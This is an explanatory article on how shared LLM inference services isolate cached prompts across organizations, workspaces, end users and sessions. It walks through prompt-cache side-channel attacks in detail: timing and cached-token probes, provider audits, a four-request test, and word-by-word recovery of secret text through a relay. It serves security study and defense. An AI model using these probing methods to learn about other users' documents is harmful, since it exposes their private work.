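# Organizations, end users and sessions as isolation boundaries in shared AI inference

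## How requests from different people share one AI service

Inference means running a trained AI model to answer requests. Most organizations that use large language models buy inference from a provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The provider runs the model and sells access to it through an API, an interface that other programs call over the network. Many buyers are software companies that build an application, such as a tool for lawyers, which calls the provider's API on behalf of its own users. These people or firms are the end users. An application with thousands of end users may need only one account with the provider. "Account" here means whatever unit the provider uses to tell its customers apart, whether an organization, a workspace, a project or a subscription.

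Providers keep costs down by running many requests on the same machines and reusing work from one request in the next. An isolation boundary limits that sharing so that requests on one side reveal nothing about requests on the other. Providers draw these boundaries around accounts, so the end users of one application share a boundary, whether or not they trust each other.

A contract-review application, for example, might have a single provider account. Alice and Bob, who work at rival firms, both use the application, but neither deals with the provider. Alice uploads a 50-page draft supply agreement and asks for its key terms. Three minutes later, Bob uploads a contract too.

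### Tokens, key-value states and the prompt cache

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often short words or parts of longer ones. Alice's agreement might be 30,000 tokens long, and her question about 20. The application adds other text before sending them to the model. For example, NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* describes a travel assistant that adds standing instructions, today's date and a list of local events to a one-line request. The full text the model receives is called the prompt. In the contract application, assume that every prompt starts with the same 3,000 tokens of instructions and tool definitions, followed by the contract and then the question.

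The model handles a prompt in two phases, called prefill and decode (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Break the Cache*). During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and computes a set of numbers for each token, called the key-value state. During decode, it writes the answer one token at a time, using those states at each step instead of reprocessing the prompt.

In these models, a token's state depends only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same 33,000 tokens therefore have the same states for those tokens, even if they end with different questions. A server can keep the states from the first prompt and skip most of the prefill for the second. The stored states are called a prompt cache or prefix cache, and a request whose beginning is already stored there is a cache hit. Reuse stops at the first token that differs. If the application put each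 user's name before the contract, Bob's prompt would stop matching Alice's at the name, and the server could not reuse the states for the contract.

Real caches work in blocks of tokens. *Automatic Prefix Caching*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source inference engine vLLM, gives an example with four-token blocks. The first ten tokens of a 14-token prompt match an earlier prompt, but the engine reuses only eight because the third block matches only halfway. The engine identifies each block by a hash, a short value computed from the block's tokens and everything before them. An operator can include another value, called a salt, in the hash to prevent separate groups of requests from sharing cached blocks.

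Commercial services add minimum lengths and expiry times. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, its recent models cache prompts of 512 tokens or more, and an entry lasts five minutes by default, restarting with each use. OpenAI sets the minimum at 1,024 tokens on its current models and keeps entries for at least 30 minutes. It stores the key-value states, not the text. A cache hit does not show Bob any of Alice's text, since he must already have sent the identical text to get one, but he may learn that somebody sent it before him.

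### Two signs of a cache hit

The first sign is speed. Time to first token is the delay between sending a request and receiving the first piece of the answer. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, break it down as follows:

time to first token = network and gateway time + waiting time in the queue + time in the prefill steps

An engine runs prefill in steps, each with a fixed token budget (2,048 in the test setup). With the standing instructions already in the cache, Alice's prompt has 30,020 tokens left to process, which takes at least 15 steps. If Bob uploads the same draft while it is still cached, his prompt takes one step.

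On real services, the speedup from caching is less consistent. Lumer and colleagues ran research agents with 10,000-token instructions on four commercial models. The best caching strategy for each model cut the time to first token by 6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 31% (GPT-4o), but caching the full context made GPT-4o's responses about 9% slower. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) sent pairs of 4,096-token prompts that shared their first 3,891 tokens. With both prompts under one account, cache hits at the provider Fireworks averaged 403 milliseconds, compared with 445 for misses. At OpenAI, the difference was too small to distinguish from noise. At Groq, another provider, hits took longer than misses (766 milliseconds compared with 460), although Groq's own token counts confirmed that caching worked. Anyone who wants to detect cache hits from response times therefore has to measure first how hits affect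 those times on that service.

Longer prompts give a clearer timing signal. On the Anthropic, OpenAI and Gemini APIs, Sun and Xiao compared fresh prompts of at least 98,000 tokens with prompts of 64 tokens. They could tell them apart from a single response time with an advantage of 0.76 to above 0.99, where 0 is guessing and 1 is always right. The comparison involved no cache hits, but it shows that skipping a very long prefill would be easy to detect.

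The second sign needs no stopwatch. Providers charge less for cached tokens, so they report how many there were. OpenAI returns the number in a field named `cached_tokens`. Anthropic returns separate counts for tokens read from the cache, tokens newly written to it, and the rest. If the application marks the end of its instructions and the end of the contract as points to cache, and other end users have kept the instructions in the cache, the counts would run like this:

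| Request | Read from cache | Written to cache | Other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's draft agreement | 3,000 | 30,000 | 20 |
| Bob, with a different contract | 3,000 | 30,000 | 20 |
| Bob, with the same draft agreement | 33,000 | 0 | 20 |

At Anthropic's prices for Claude Opus 5.5, writing the 30,000 contract tokens to the cache costs 15 cents and reading them costs 0.6 cents, so the bill shows whether the contract was already cached, just as the token count does. Both figures go to the application, which holds the account, and Bob sees them only if the application passes them on, for instance on a usage page or through a metered price. He can always observe the response time, though it includes any delay the application adds.

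### Shared computation, shared queues and shared context

The prompt cache is one of three things that Alice's and Bob's requests can have in common, and the risks differ a good deal.

Cached computation can reveal whether the service has recently processed a given text. In NVIDIA's travel example, an attacker sends a series of itinerary requests, called probes, changing the city and then the month, and watches for faster responses, which indicate a match with another person's request. The example is simplified, since block sizes and minimum lengths would hide differences of a word or two in a short prompt, but a 50-page contract is long enough for a match to be detectable.

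Reuse can also alter the answer slightly. Anthropic states that prompt caching does not change a response, and vLLM's developers make the same claim about caching in their documentation. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) found that outputs can change in vLLM and in llama.cpp, another open-source engine. Reusing stored states can change the order in which a computer adds rounded numbers, and the tiny difference that results sometimes changes which token the model chooses. On llama.cpp, with a small Qwen model on 80 multi-step tool-use tasks, the cached and recomputed runs diverged in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and in 82.5% with weights compressed to four bits. In a separate test on school mathematics, some answers changed from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable net change in accuracy. The measurements did not cover commercial services, so Anthropic's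 statement about Claude may still hold.

**The batch and the queue** are shared even when nothing in the prompts matches. An engine processes parts of several requests in each step and by default admits waiting requests in order of arrival. If Alice's 30,000 tokens are ahead of Bob's question, Bob waits. His delay depends on how much work others have sent. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) shows that it also depends on whether a request ahead of his hit the cache. Batching can change the wording of a response too. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes how one prompt can get different completions depending on which other users' requests ran alongside it.

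**The context** is the text that the model reads, and sharing it is the most direct way for information to leak. If a passage from Alice's contract ends up in Bob's prompt, the model can quote it to him, with no need for him to measure timing. This could happen if the application attached the wrong conversation history, searched one document store for all its customers, or kept a shared memory of past work. Such a mistake is usually the application's, because the application assembles the prompt. The provider receives a valid request and can't tell whose text it contains.

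### From the organization down to the request

To isolate Alice's requests from Bob's, some party must know which requests belong to whom. A chain of identities connects the provider to each request, and the provider knows only part of that chain.

The organization, which is the provider's customer, is the top level. It can divide its use into smaller units, called workspaces at Anthropic and projects at other providers. Anthropic's *Workspaces* describes them as a way to separate projects, environments or teams. The next level down is the API key, a secret string that authorizes its holder to send requests and charge them to the account. Every Anthropic request runs in exactly one workspace, and a successful response includes identifiers for the organization, the workspace and the request.

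The key sent with a request does not identify the end user or the session. A session is a single conversation or a single run of an agent, and it may consist of dozens of requests. Normally, only the application's own records identify users and sessions. If the application reaches the provider through a relay, a service that forwards requests under its own credentials, the provider may not see which application sent a request either. Fahey notes that traffic from one such relay, OpenRouter, looks to a provider like traffic from a single organization.

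An application can partly fill this gap by labelling its requests. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends that developers send an optional safety identifier, a scrambled form of the end user's name or email address, with each request. This helps trace abuse to one person. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* documents a similar label, still in beta, which attributes a request to either an individual end user or a company that buys access through a reseller. OpenAI has a different parameter, also optional, called the prompt cache key, for separating what end users can reuse from the cache.

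### "Tenant" and "user" change meaning along the chain

Engineers call a system multitenant when several customers share it, and they call each customer a tenant. Microsoft's *Architect multitenant solutions on Azure* distinguishes tenants from users, treating many users from one company as one tenant. But Microsoft asks architects to decide whether a tenant in their product is a customer, a single user, or a group such as a team or a family. It also warns that its own identity service uses "tenant" to mean something else.

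The provider treats the contract-review company as one tenant, even though that company has Alice's firm and Bob's firm as separate tenants of its own. A provider can therefore keep its promise to isolate its tenants while Alice and Bob share a cache.

The meaning of "user" shifts in the same way. On Anthropic's workspace pages, a user is a member of the customer's organization, such as a developer at the contract-review company with permission to create API keys. OpenAI's safety guidance uses the word for people who use the developer's product, which would include Alice and Bob. A developer who reads about per-user keys or per-user spending limits has to check which meaning applies. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, gives a separate key to each person who signs in through an organization, but those people are the organization's members, not its customers.

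When Alice and Bob each send a request, and the application calls the provider directly with one key, the provider's view is this:

| Identity | Alice's request | Bob's request |
|---|---|---|
| Organization | The contract-review company | The same |
| Workspace or project | The application's | The same |
| API key | The application's | The same |
| End user | Unknown, unless the application sends a label | Unknown, unless the application sends a label |
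| Session | Unknown, unless the application uses a provider feature that tracks it | Unknown, unless the application uses a provider feature that tracks it |
| Request | Its own identifier | Its own identifier |

The two firms' names may well appear in the contracts, but the provider treats them as ordinary prompt text and does not use them to decide who may reuse which cached content. If Bob's upload matches Alice's draft and the application has sent nothing to separate them, the provider records one customer sending the same document twice. Sun and Xiao call this a self-hit, a cache hit on something the same account put there.

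## The organization or workspace as the boundary

Account-level isolation compares two accounts: the one sending a new request, and the one whose earlier request put the matching text in the prompt cache. The rule is:

a request may reuse a cache entry only if the same account wrote that entry

When the organization or workspace is the boundary, a request may reuse any cache entry from its own account but none from another, even if the prompts are identical. The check ignores the end user, session and API key, so Bob's request may use an entry that Alice's request wrote in the same account. Sun and Xiao object that permission to send and pay for requests should not expose the account's other prompts, for instance when a reseller serves all its customers through one account.

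The rule permits reuse but does not guarantee it. OpenAI keeps cached states on individual machines, and traffic above 15 requests per minute can spill over to other machines, so Bob's request may reach one that never processed Alice's agreement. A cache miss alone does not prove that a boundary exists, so a convincing test also has to show that the first account would have got a hit.

### What each provider treats as an account

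The table below is based on documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google Cloud and Fireworks. The OpenAI, Anthropic and Google entries date from autumn 2026, and the Azure entry from May.

| Service | Requests that can share cached work | When caching happens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Same organization and processing region | By default |
| Claude API, Claude Platform on AWS, Claude in Microsoft Foundry | Same workspace | When a request asks for it |
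| Claude on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud | Same organization | When a request asks for it |
| Azure OpenAI | Same Azure subscription | By default, with no opt-out |
| Gemini on Google Cloud | Same project | By default, but customers can turn it off |
| Fireworks, serverless | Same Fireworks account | By default |
| Fireworks, dedicated deployment | All requests to the deployment, unless they carry different isolation keys | By default |

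An OpenAI organization that has some requests processed in Europe and others in the United States has at least two separate caches, because cached work does not cross regional boundaries. *KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed the providers' documentation in August, found that dividing an OpenAI organization into projects does not create separate caches, although projects do control how data is handled.

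An Azure subscription is a unit for managing and paying for cloud resources, and a large company often has several. Google Cloud projects serve a similar purpose. Google also offers Gemini through a separate developer API, which caches by default for Gemini 2.5 and newer models. Sun and colleagues list the project as the documented boundary there too.

A dedicated deployment at Fireworks reserves capacity for one customer. Fireworks acknowledges that such a deployment may serve a multi-tenant application, and that someone could then learn from response times that a particular prompt is in the cache. It calls this a minor risk and offers a per-request label, the isolation key, to address it.

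Google Cloud also advises customers to isolate cached data within a project, by limiting it to each user's session and matching cache boundaries to end users' permissions, so that an agent cannot reuse one person's data or credentials for another. With explicit caching, an application can do this by creating a separate cache for each user, since a request must name the cache it wants. Implicit caching looks for matching prompts automatically, without a named cache. A customer can turn it off for a project, as Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* explains for the in-memory cache.

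The differences in the third column affect how much private text enters the cache. On the Claude API, a request writes a cache entry only at the points the application marks. If the contract-review company marks the end of its standing instructions but not the end of the contract, Alice and Bob can share the cached instructions while their contracts stay out of the cache. The company then pays the full input price for the contract each time Alice asks another question about it. OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onward have a similar explicit mode, in which a request with no marked points does not use the cache.

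Cache entries also last for different lengths of time, and the longer an entry lasts, the more time others in the account have to match it. Azure OpenAI's in-memory cache drops an entry within an hour of its last use. Its extended cache, the default for models newer than GPT-5.4, can keep one for up to 24 hours. Google Cloud sets the same upper limit for implicit caching. On some Gemini models, it moves entries to durable storage when memory runs short instead of discarding them.

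### The same model can have different boundaries

Suppose the contract-review company uses the Claude API and gives each law firm its own workspace. Alice's firm and Bob's firm then have separate caches. If the company moves the application to Amazon Bedrock, the two firms can share a cache again, even if the model and prompts stay the same, because the boundary there is the whole organization.

Bedrock also has workspaces, and on one of its endpoints a request selects a workspace with the same header that Anthropic uses on its own API. AWS's *Projects and workspaces on the bedrock-mantle endpoint* lists their functions as access control, cost tracking and usage monitoring. According to Anthropic's documentation, workspaces on Bedrock don't separate caches, though a developer could reasonably assume that they do. Workspaces do separate caches on Claude Platform on AWS, another way to reach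 Claude through Amazon's cloud, so the boundary depends on which of the two services a developer uses.

The cache boundary for OpenAI's models also depends on where a customer buys access. Two departments with separate Azure subscriptions have separate caches on Azure OpenAI. If they bought directly from OpenAI and set up two projects in one organization, they could share a cache.

### The 2024 audit

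Some services used to share caches between customers who had nothing to do with each other. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They distinguished three levels of sharing:

- per user, where only the person who sent a prompt can get a hit on it
- per organization, where any member can
- global, where any customer of the provider can

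To test a level, the researchers chose two users as far apart as that level allows, such as two members of the same organization. One user, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, each of which counts as a token. The other, acting as the attacker, sent a prompt that matched the first 95% of the victim's and measured the time to first token. For comparison, the researchers also timed fresh random prompts, which could not be in the cache. They collected 250 timings of each kind, in random order.

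They compared the two sets of times with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = the maximum over all times t of (share of attempted hits faster than t − share of misses faster than t)

Without caching, both sets come from the same distribution, and D should be small. The researchers reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests, and they tightened this threshold when they ran several tests on one service. On some services, a hit became detectable only after repeated victim requests, probably because each server had its own cache. The embedding models at OpenAI and Azure required 25 victim requests.

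The audit detected caching at eight providers and global sharing at seven of them: Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, global sharing affected an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI shared the cache for its chat model GPT-4o mini only within an organization, as did Anthropic, the eighth provider, for Claude 3 Haiku. Both results matched the companies' documentation at the time.

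The count of eight is a minimum because the test relied on timing, which could miss some caching. DeepSeek, for example, reported cached tokens, but Gu and colleagues could not distinguish its cache hits from its misses by speed. The token counts did show that DeepSeek kept users' caches separate.

In October 2024 the researchers told the affected providers what they had found, then waited more than 60 days before publishing. At least five providers made changes, such as ending sharing across organizations or updating their documentation. OpenAI fixed the embedding model before the paper came out. Fireworks now documents separate caches for serverless accounts and gives preventing timing attacks as one reason.

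The audit recommends per-user caching, but this may not isolate Alice and Bob from each other. In the audit, a "user" is a person with a login at the provider, and neither Alice nor Bob has one. If the application sends everyone's requests under one identity, even the strictest of the three levels treats them as the same user.

### Later tests of the documented boundaries

About a year after the audit, Fahey tested whether three providers kept separately registered accounts apart. The tests ran from November 12 to December 8, 2025, on one model at each provider, with 250 pairs of requests for each combination of accounts. Fahey checked for cache hits in two ways, by testing for a difference in timing with the audit's threshold and by looking for reports of cached tokens. Neither method detected a hit across accounts at any of the three providers.

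| Provider | Evidence of caching within one account | Mean time across accounts, attempted hit and miss | Cached tokens reported across accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Token counts | 900 and 870 ms | None |
| Groq | Timing and token counts | 292 and 432 ms | None |
| Fireworks | Timing | 379 and 374 ms | Not available |

The evidence varies in strength. At OpenAI, timing could not reveal hits even within one account, so the result there depends on the token counts. If the 250 probes were independent, finding no hits is good evidence that fewer than about 1.2% of such probes would have produced a hit across accounts on that model during the test.

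Groq's average times differed in the direction that cache sharing would produce. The p-value was 0.008, which is below the common threshold of 0.05 but far above Fahey's threshold of one in 100 million. Groq's token counts showed no sharing, and they are better evidence than the times because Groq had returned cache hits more slowly than misses within one account. For Fireworks, Fahey had only timing data. The times for the two kinds of request were nearly identical, but this kind of test could miss occasional sharing.

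Sun and colleagues relied on token counts and included a check for failed caching in each test. One account sends a new random prompt, a second account sends the same prompt, the first account repeats it, and the second account sends an unrelated prompt. If the second request shows cached tokens and the fourth does not, the second account has read the first account's cache entry. If only the third request shows cached tokens, the cache was working but the second account could not reach the entry.

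They ran this test at providers whose names they withheld. At "Provider B", the repeat from the first workspace got a cache hit and the request from a second workspace did not, as expected with a workspace boundary.

"Provider C" gave a different result. The researchers confirmed the identities of two teams through the API, then sent requests from both with the same newly created identifier for conversation and routing. The number of cached tokens rose by 832 above a background of 128. The teams evidently had access to some of the same cached work, but the experiment never varied the identifier, so it can't show whether the identifier made the sharing possible. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the provider's documentation, because account-level isolation permits sharing between teams if a team at Provider C is only a subdivision of the account.

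### Keys, departments and test systems

A separate API key does not necessarily bring a separate cache. Sun and colleagues distinguish keys from enforced domains, the groups of requests that a provider actually keeps apart. What matters is how many enforced domains a customer's keys lead to. Applied to common arrangements, the documented rules give these results:

| Arrangement | OpenAI API | Claude API | Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Gemini on Google Cloud |
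|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys for one project or workspace | Can share | Can share | Can share | Can share |
| Two projects or workspaces in one organization | Can share | Separate | Can share | Separate |
| Two organizations | Separate | Separate | Separate | Separate |

"Can share" means that the provider has not promised separation. The provider may divide its caches more finely, but customers can't rely on that.

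**Two API keys in one workspace.** The contract-review company might create one key for Alice's firm and another for Bob's. It could then shut off one firm's access without affecting the other, but both keys would use the same cache. The same is true inside many companies that use Claude Code, because Anthropic puts all of an organization's personal Claude Code keys in one automatically created workspace, so their developers can share cached work.

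A single key can also reach several separate caches, because Anthropic issues some keys that are not tied to a workspace, and the caller specifies a workspace in each request. The number of keys therefore does not indicate the number of boundaries. By default, an organization can have at most 1,000 workspaces, a limit that matters most to relays and other services with many customers.

Suppose a company's personnel department uses a model to analyze a confidential restructuring plan. A sales employee at the same company with a leaked copy could send it to the same model and check for a cache hit, which would indicate that someone in the organization was working on that exact text. The employee would also have to reproduce any instructions that the personnel department's tool puts before the plan.

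Gu and colleagues describe a similar case in which a chief executive knows things that other members of the organization should not. They consider the risk slight because the organization's owner decides who can join, and they suggest separate organizations for groups of employees who need to be kept apart. Separate workspaces are enough on the Claude API, as are separate projects on Google Cloud, but a company using OpenAI would still need a second organization.

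Controlling membership helps less when the members are not the people writing the prompts. An internal assistant may send every employee's questions under one service account, so the provider sees one permitted member. Two departments can then be separate trust domains, or groups that should not learn about each other's requests, within a single account. Sun and Xiao point out that only a layer that has information about such a division can draw the boundary. Here that layer is the assistant, which can identify the employee who asked each question.

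Developers test changes on a staging system, which is a copy of the application, before releasing them to customers in the production system. If both systems use the same key and workspace, the provider cannot tell test requests from real ones. The two systems often send the same instructions and tool definitions, so a document uploaded to staging can match one that a customer has just uploaded to production.

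A tester who can read the provider's raw responses can notice this more easily than Bob, because those responses include the number of cached tokens. An outside contractor working on the staging system who had a copy of Alice's agreement could check whether a customer had recently submitted it. The sharing also distorts measurements, because a test run can leave the instructions in the cache and make the next production request cheaper and perhaps faster than it would have been on its own.

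Anthropic recommends separate workspaces for development, staging and production. It cites rate limits and monitoring, but on its own API separate workspaces also have separate caches. AWS gives the same advice for Bedrock projects, but those projects still share a cache. Separate projects within one OpenAI organization do not separate the caches either. If developers changed the instructions in staging, the documents after them would stop matching those cached from production, but only until the developers released the same change to production.

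## What one end user can learn about another inside the same account

When isolation is only at the account level, two end users of the same account, Alice and Bob, share a cache, so Bob's requests may reuse work done for Alice's. If Bob already has a copy of a text, he may be able to confirm that someone else in the account sent it recently. Recovering a text he has never seen is much harder, because he has to guess it piece by piece and use cache hits to tell which guesses are right.

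The early attacks mostly tried to recover prompt text, on servers that the researchers ran themselves. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues), presented at a security conference in February 2025, describes PROMPTPEEK, an attack on the open-source inference engine SGLang. SGLang can serve the waiting request with the longest cached match first, so the order of the responses showed which guess had matched. In one example, an attacker who knew a prompt's template needed 60 requests to learn a person's gender, age, weight and height. In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*, Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) recovered parts of an application's standing instructions from response times alone. They also used a local SGLang server and needed an average of 111 requests per recovered token.

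### Timing from inside the victim's account

Sun and Xiao measured how much account-level isolation helps when the attacker and the victim share an account. They ran two copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, each on its own NVIDIA L40S GPU. A router chose a copy for each request based on each copy's load and cached text. Simulated conversations and document questions kept between 12 and 39 requests in progress.

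In each trial, the victim sent a prompt that began either with the text the attacker was checking for or with a different text, with equal probability. The attacker sent one probe 0.2 seconds after the victim received a first token, and had to guess from the probe's time to first token which text the victim had sent. The advantage in the table below translates into a success rate as follows:

probability of a correct guess = (1 + advantage) / 2

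| Attacker in the victim's account | Isolation by account | No protection |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage with 7,168 matching tokens, 95% upper bound | 0.263 | 0.285 |
| Advantage with 2,048 matching tokens, 95% upper bound | 0.055 | 0.041 |
| Victim's prompt picked out of eight candidates | 27.7% of trials | 28.3% of trials |

With 7,168 matching tokens, the attacker did about as well under account isolation as with no protection. Noise alone could produce a bound of about 0.08 in this test, so both 7,168-token results show a real leak, while the 2,048-token results show no detectable leak. Under account isolation, the attacker detected nothing when probing from a different account. Sun and Xiao's defense, which hides cache hits from other requests even within an account, also reduced the signal to the level of noise.

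The leak from a single probe is modest, since an advantage of 0.263 means an attacker guesses correctly at most 63% of the time. In the eight-candidate test, the attacker used the leak by sending each candidate once, in random order, and choosing the one with the fastest first token. Random guessing would have succeeded in 12.5% of trials.

The attacker also succeeded more often when it tried the right candidate early. In the runs without protection, the success rate was 42% to 65% when the right candidate came first and 9% to 18% when it was among the last three, probably because the attacker's own long probes had pushed the victim's text out of the cache by then. An attacker with fewer candidates to try could therefore do better than 27.7%.

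Averaging repeated probes of the same text does not work, because the first probe puts the text in the cache and the later ones match it. To estimate how much independent chances would help, Sun and Xiao pooled probes, each with a different victim and text. Without protection, and after a correction for server load, a single probe gave the attacker an advantage of between 0.41 and 0.49, and pooling 32 probes raised it to between 0.91 and 0.97. Bob would get independent chances only if Alice's firm kept uploading new documents that he also had.

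The token counts revealed far more than the response times, so an attacker who could read them would have little reason to measure time. Under account isolation, cached tokens were reported for 1,666 (98%) of the 1,701 probes that should have matched, and for none of the probes sent from another account.

### The four-request test

Because the counts are so clear, Sun and colleagues relied on them in the four-request test that they also ran on providers' accounts. Here, Alice sends a new random text, Bob sends the same text, Alice repeats it, and Bob sends a different one. The researchers write the result as four numbers, one for each request, where h stands for the number of tokens read from the cache:

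| Cached tokens | Reading |
|---|---|
| [0, h, h, 0] | Bob's request reused work cached for the text Alice had sent |
| [0, 0, h, 0] | Caching worked, but Bob's request did not reach Alice's entry |
| [0, 0, 0, 0] | Inconclusive, since nothing shows that caching worked |
| [0, h, h, h] | Inconclusive, since an unrelated text also produced a hit |

Bob sends the final request to check that his earlier cache hit came from the shared text and not from something common to every prompt on the service.

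Every prompt in the contract application includes the same 3,000 tokens of standing instructions. If those were already in the cache and two test users uploaded the same random 30,000-token document, the cached-token counts would be 3,000, 33,000, 33,000 and 3,000. Subtracting the instructions gives [0, 30,000, 30,000, 0], which means the two users share a cache. Sun and colleagues sent two customers' requests through a single OpenAI credential, using five different relay programs, and got [0, 1,408, 1,408, 0] each time.

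A positive result applies to one direction, one route to the model and one period of time. Outside a controlled test, Bob would learn only that someone who shares the cache had sent the text, not who it was. Sun and colleagues point out that senders are less anonymous when there are fewer customers. If the contract application served only two firms that handle supply agreements of this kind, a hit would almost identify the sender.

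### Recovering eight unknown words

Sun and colleagues also tested whether cached-token counts could reveal text that the attacker did not have. The secret was a sequence of eight words, each chosen from the same four known words, which allows 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences, or 16 bits. A victim account that the researchers controlled used a commercial relay to send a Grok model about 960 words that the attacker knew, followed by the secret. The attacker used a separate account.

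The relay's cached-token counts were precise enough to show a difference of one token. At the first position, the correct word produced a count of 1,127, and each of the three wrong words produced 1,126. The attacker kept the correct word and moved on to the next position, so one mistake would have spoiled every later choice, but all eight choices were right.

The experiment took 258 requests and about 54 seconds. The attack used 128 requests, the victim sent two, and the other 128 repeated the attack without the victim's text. The candidates tied in that repeat, so the signal in the real attack came from the victim's prompt, not from entries that the attacker's own requests had written.

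This was a favorable case, with a tiny vocabulary of one-token words. The researchers designed the procedure to abstain whenever a control failed, and it did so in both runs of a wider test with eight candidates per position. The correct word stood out at all seven positions they evaluated, but in each run, none of the shared text was in the cache for the request testing one wrong word, possibly because the entry had expired or the request had gone to another server. This made the comparison unfair, so the procedure stopped.

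Not all models report exact token counts. Of eleven Grok models offered by one relay, only one consistently reported counts in steps of one token, and two reported them in steps of 128. In a local simulation, the researchers tried to identify 192 words, each from a public list of 2,048, given the words before it. They identified all 192 when the counts were exact, about half when the counts were in steps of two, and 16 or 17 when they were in steps of eight.

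The number of requests also grows quickly. With 2,048 candidates per position, recovering eight words would take 98,370 requests under the same controls, although an attacker who tolerated more errors could use fewer. Sun and colleagues found no commercial service on which they could reliably recover arbitrary text. Their experiment shows that recovery can work across customers who share a credential, but the more realistic danger for Alice is that Bob already has her document.

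### Bob checks a draft contract

Suppose Bob has obtained a copy of the draft supply agreement and wants to know whether a rival has already had it reviewed. He uploads his copy to the application and looks for signs of a cache hit. Song and colleagues describe a similar case in which a law firm that uses such a tool could reveal its part in a merger or lawsuit, even to someone who already knows what the document says.

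The check works only if everything up to the end of the contract matches, including the model and any settings that affect the prompt. The application adds the same standing instructions to Bob's prompt as to Alice's, so Bob doesn't need to know them, whereas an outsider with direct access to the provider's API would have to reproduce them.

His file must also produce the same tokens as Alice's. An identical PDF should, if the application extracts the text the same way each time. A scan, a Word version or a copy with a different date on the first page probably would not.

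The prompt must reach a minimum length to be cached, which is 1,024 tokens on OpenAI's current models. This minimum applies to the whole beginning of the prompt, and the 3,000 tokens of instructions already exceed it, so even a one-page letter from Alice placed after them can be cached. Long instructions are common in AI agents. Sun and colleagues examined 17 publicly available prompts from the coding tools Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and each began with at least 1,559 tokens that would be the same on every run.

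Bob also has to upload his copy before Alice's cache entry expires. By default, he has five minutes from its last use at Anthropic and at least 30 minutes at OpenAI. OpenAI also sells a minimum lifetime of 12 hours, which raises the price of writing to the cache to 2.5 times the ordinary input price. OpenAI suggests this option for stable reference material, but an application that used it for uploaded contracts would give Bob at least 12 hours.

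Bob would learn little from a miss, which could mean that nobody had uploaded the draft, that the entry had expired, or that his request had reached a different machine. His own upload may also create an entry, so a hit on a second attempt soon afterwards could come from his first.

### How the prompt's layout changes the test

Whether Bob's upload can match also depends on the cache breakpoints, which are the points in a prompt where the provider can save its work for reuse. On OpenAI's models from GPT-5.6 onward, a request can reuse a cache entry only if the entry ends at a point the request checks. By default, OpenAI saves the prompt up to the end of the latest user message, but the application can set other breakpoints.

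The order of the prompt therefore matters. The table shows what Bob would have to match under several layouts on those models, assuming his request has the same structure as Alice's.

| Alice's prompt, in order | Where the cached part ends | What Bob must match |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, contract (she asks her question in a later request) | After the contract | The contract |
| Instructions, contract, question | After the question | The contract and her question |
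| Instructions, contract, question, with a breakpoint set after the contract | After the contract | The contract |
| Instructions, question, contract | After the contract | Her question and the contract |
| Instructions, name of Alice's firm, contract | After the contract | Impossible if the application inserts his own firm's name |
| Instructions, contract, question, with a breakpoint only after the instructions | After the instructions | Nothing private is in the cache |

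The need to match Alice's question protects her only if the question is hard to guess. If the application has a button labeled "Summarize key terms", Alice and Bob may send exactly the same words.

Anthropic offers a similar choice. Its automatic caching puts the breakpoint on the last part of the prompt that can be cached and moves it forward as the conversation grows. Developers can also set breakpoints themselves, up to four per request in total. A breakpoint directly after the contract saves money when Alice asks several questions about it, but it also lets Bob test whether the contract is cached without knowing any of her questions.

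When breakpoints are at the ends of messages, Bob gets no hit on the contract if his copy lacks the last page or differs by one word. He also cannot recover an unknown contract one word at a time, as in the Grok experiment, because a correct next word in the middle of a message produces no new match. He would have to guess the entire rest of the message at once.

GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, reveals more about partial matches because it has a breakpoint every 2,048 tokens. Suppose Bob has an earlier draft that matches the first 20,000 tokens of Alice's prompt. Leaving aside the hidden instructions that OpenAI adds, his request could reuse the first 18,432 tokens, or nine intervals. If he could see that count, he would learn that someone was working on another version of the agreement and that the two versions diverged somewhere in the next 2,048 tokens, or about three and a half pages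 of a 50-page contract.

Even with message-level breakpoints, a user who can only confirm guesses can recover the unknown part of a document if that part is small. A standard form might be public except for a price, and Bob might know that the price is one of ten round numbers. A cache hit on one complete version would then reveal the price. OpenAI calls this kind of guessing "cache-hit probing" in its documentation and warns that it can happen between an application's users.

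### When hidden token counts and noise are enough

Bob can observe less through an ordinary application, which shows him an answer but not the provider's response or its token counts. He can only measure how long the answer takes, and that time also includes reading his PDF, searching databases and checking the answer, which adds noise.

The objection is convincing for short prompts. Sun and colleagues looked back at 380 response times from requests that returned the whole answer at once instead of streaming it. Their balanced accuracy in telling hits from misses was 56%, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. Sun and Xiao's attacker could not detect matches of 2,048 tokens, even without an application in between.

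*CacheSolidarity* (2026) reports that the strength of the timing signal depends on the length of the matching text, the size of the model, the load and the hardware. Sun and Xiao compared 64-token prompts with much longer uncached ones on a small, fast model from each company. The extra delay for the longer prompts is roughly the time a cache hit on them could save, which gives an idea of how much the signal can vary.

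| API | Extra delay, about 16,000 tokens | Advantage | Extra delay, about 98,000 tokens | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 338 ms | 0.49 | 1,441 ms | 0.98 |
| OpenAI | 40 ms | 0.12 | 381 ms | 0.79 |
| Gemini | 95 ms | 0.43 | 759 ms | 0.99 |

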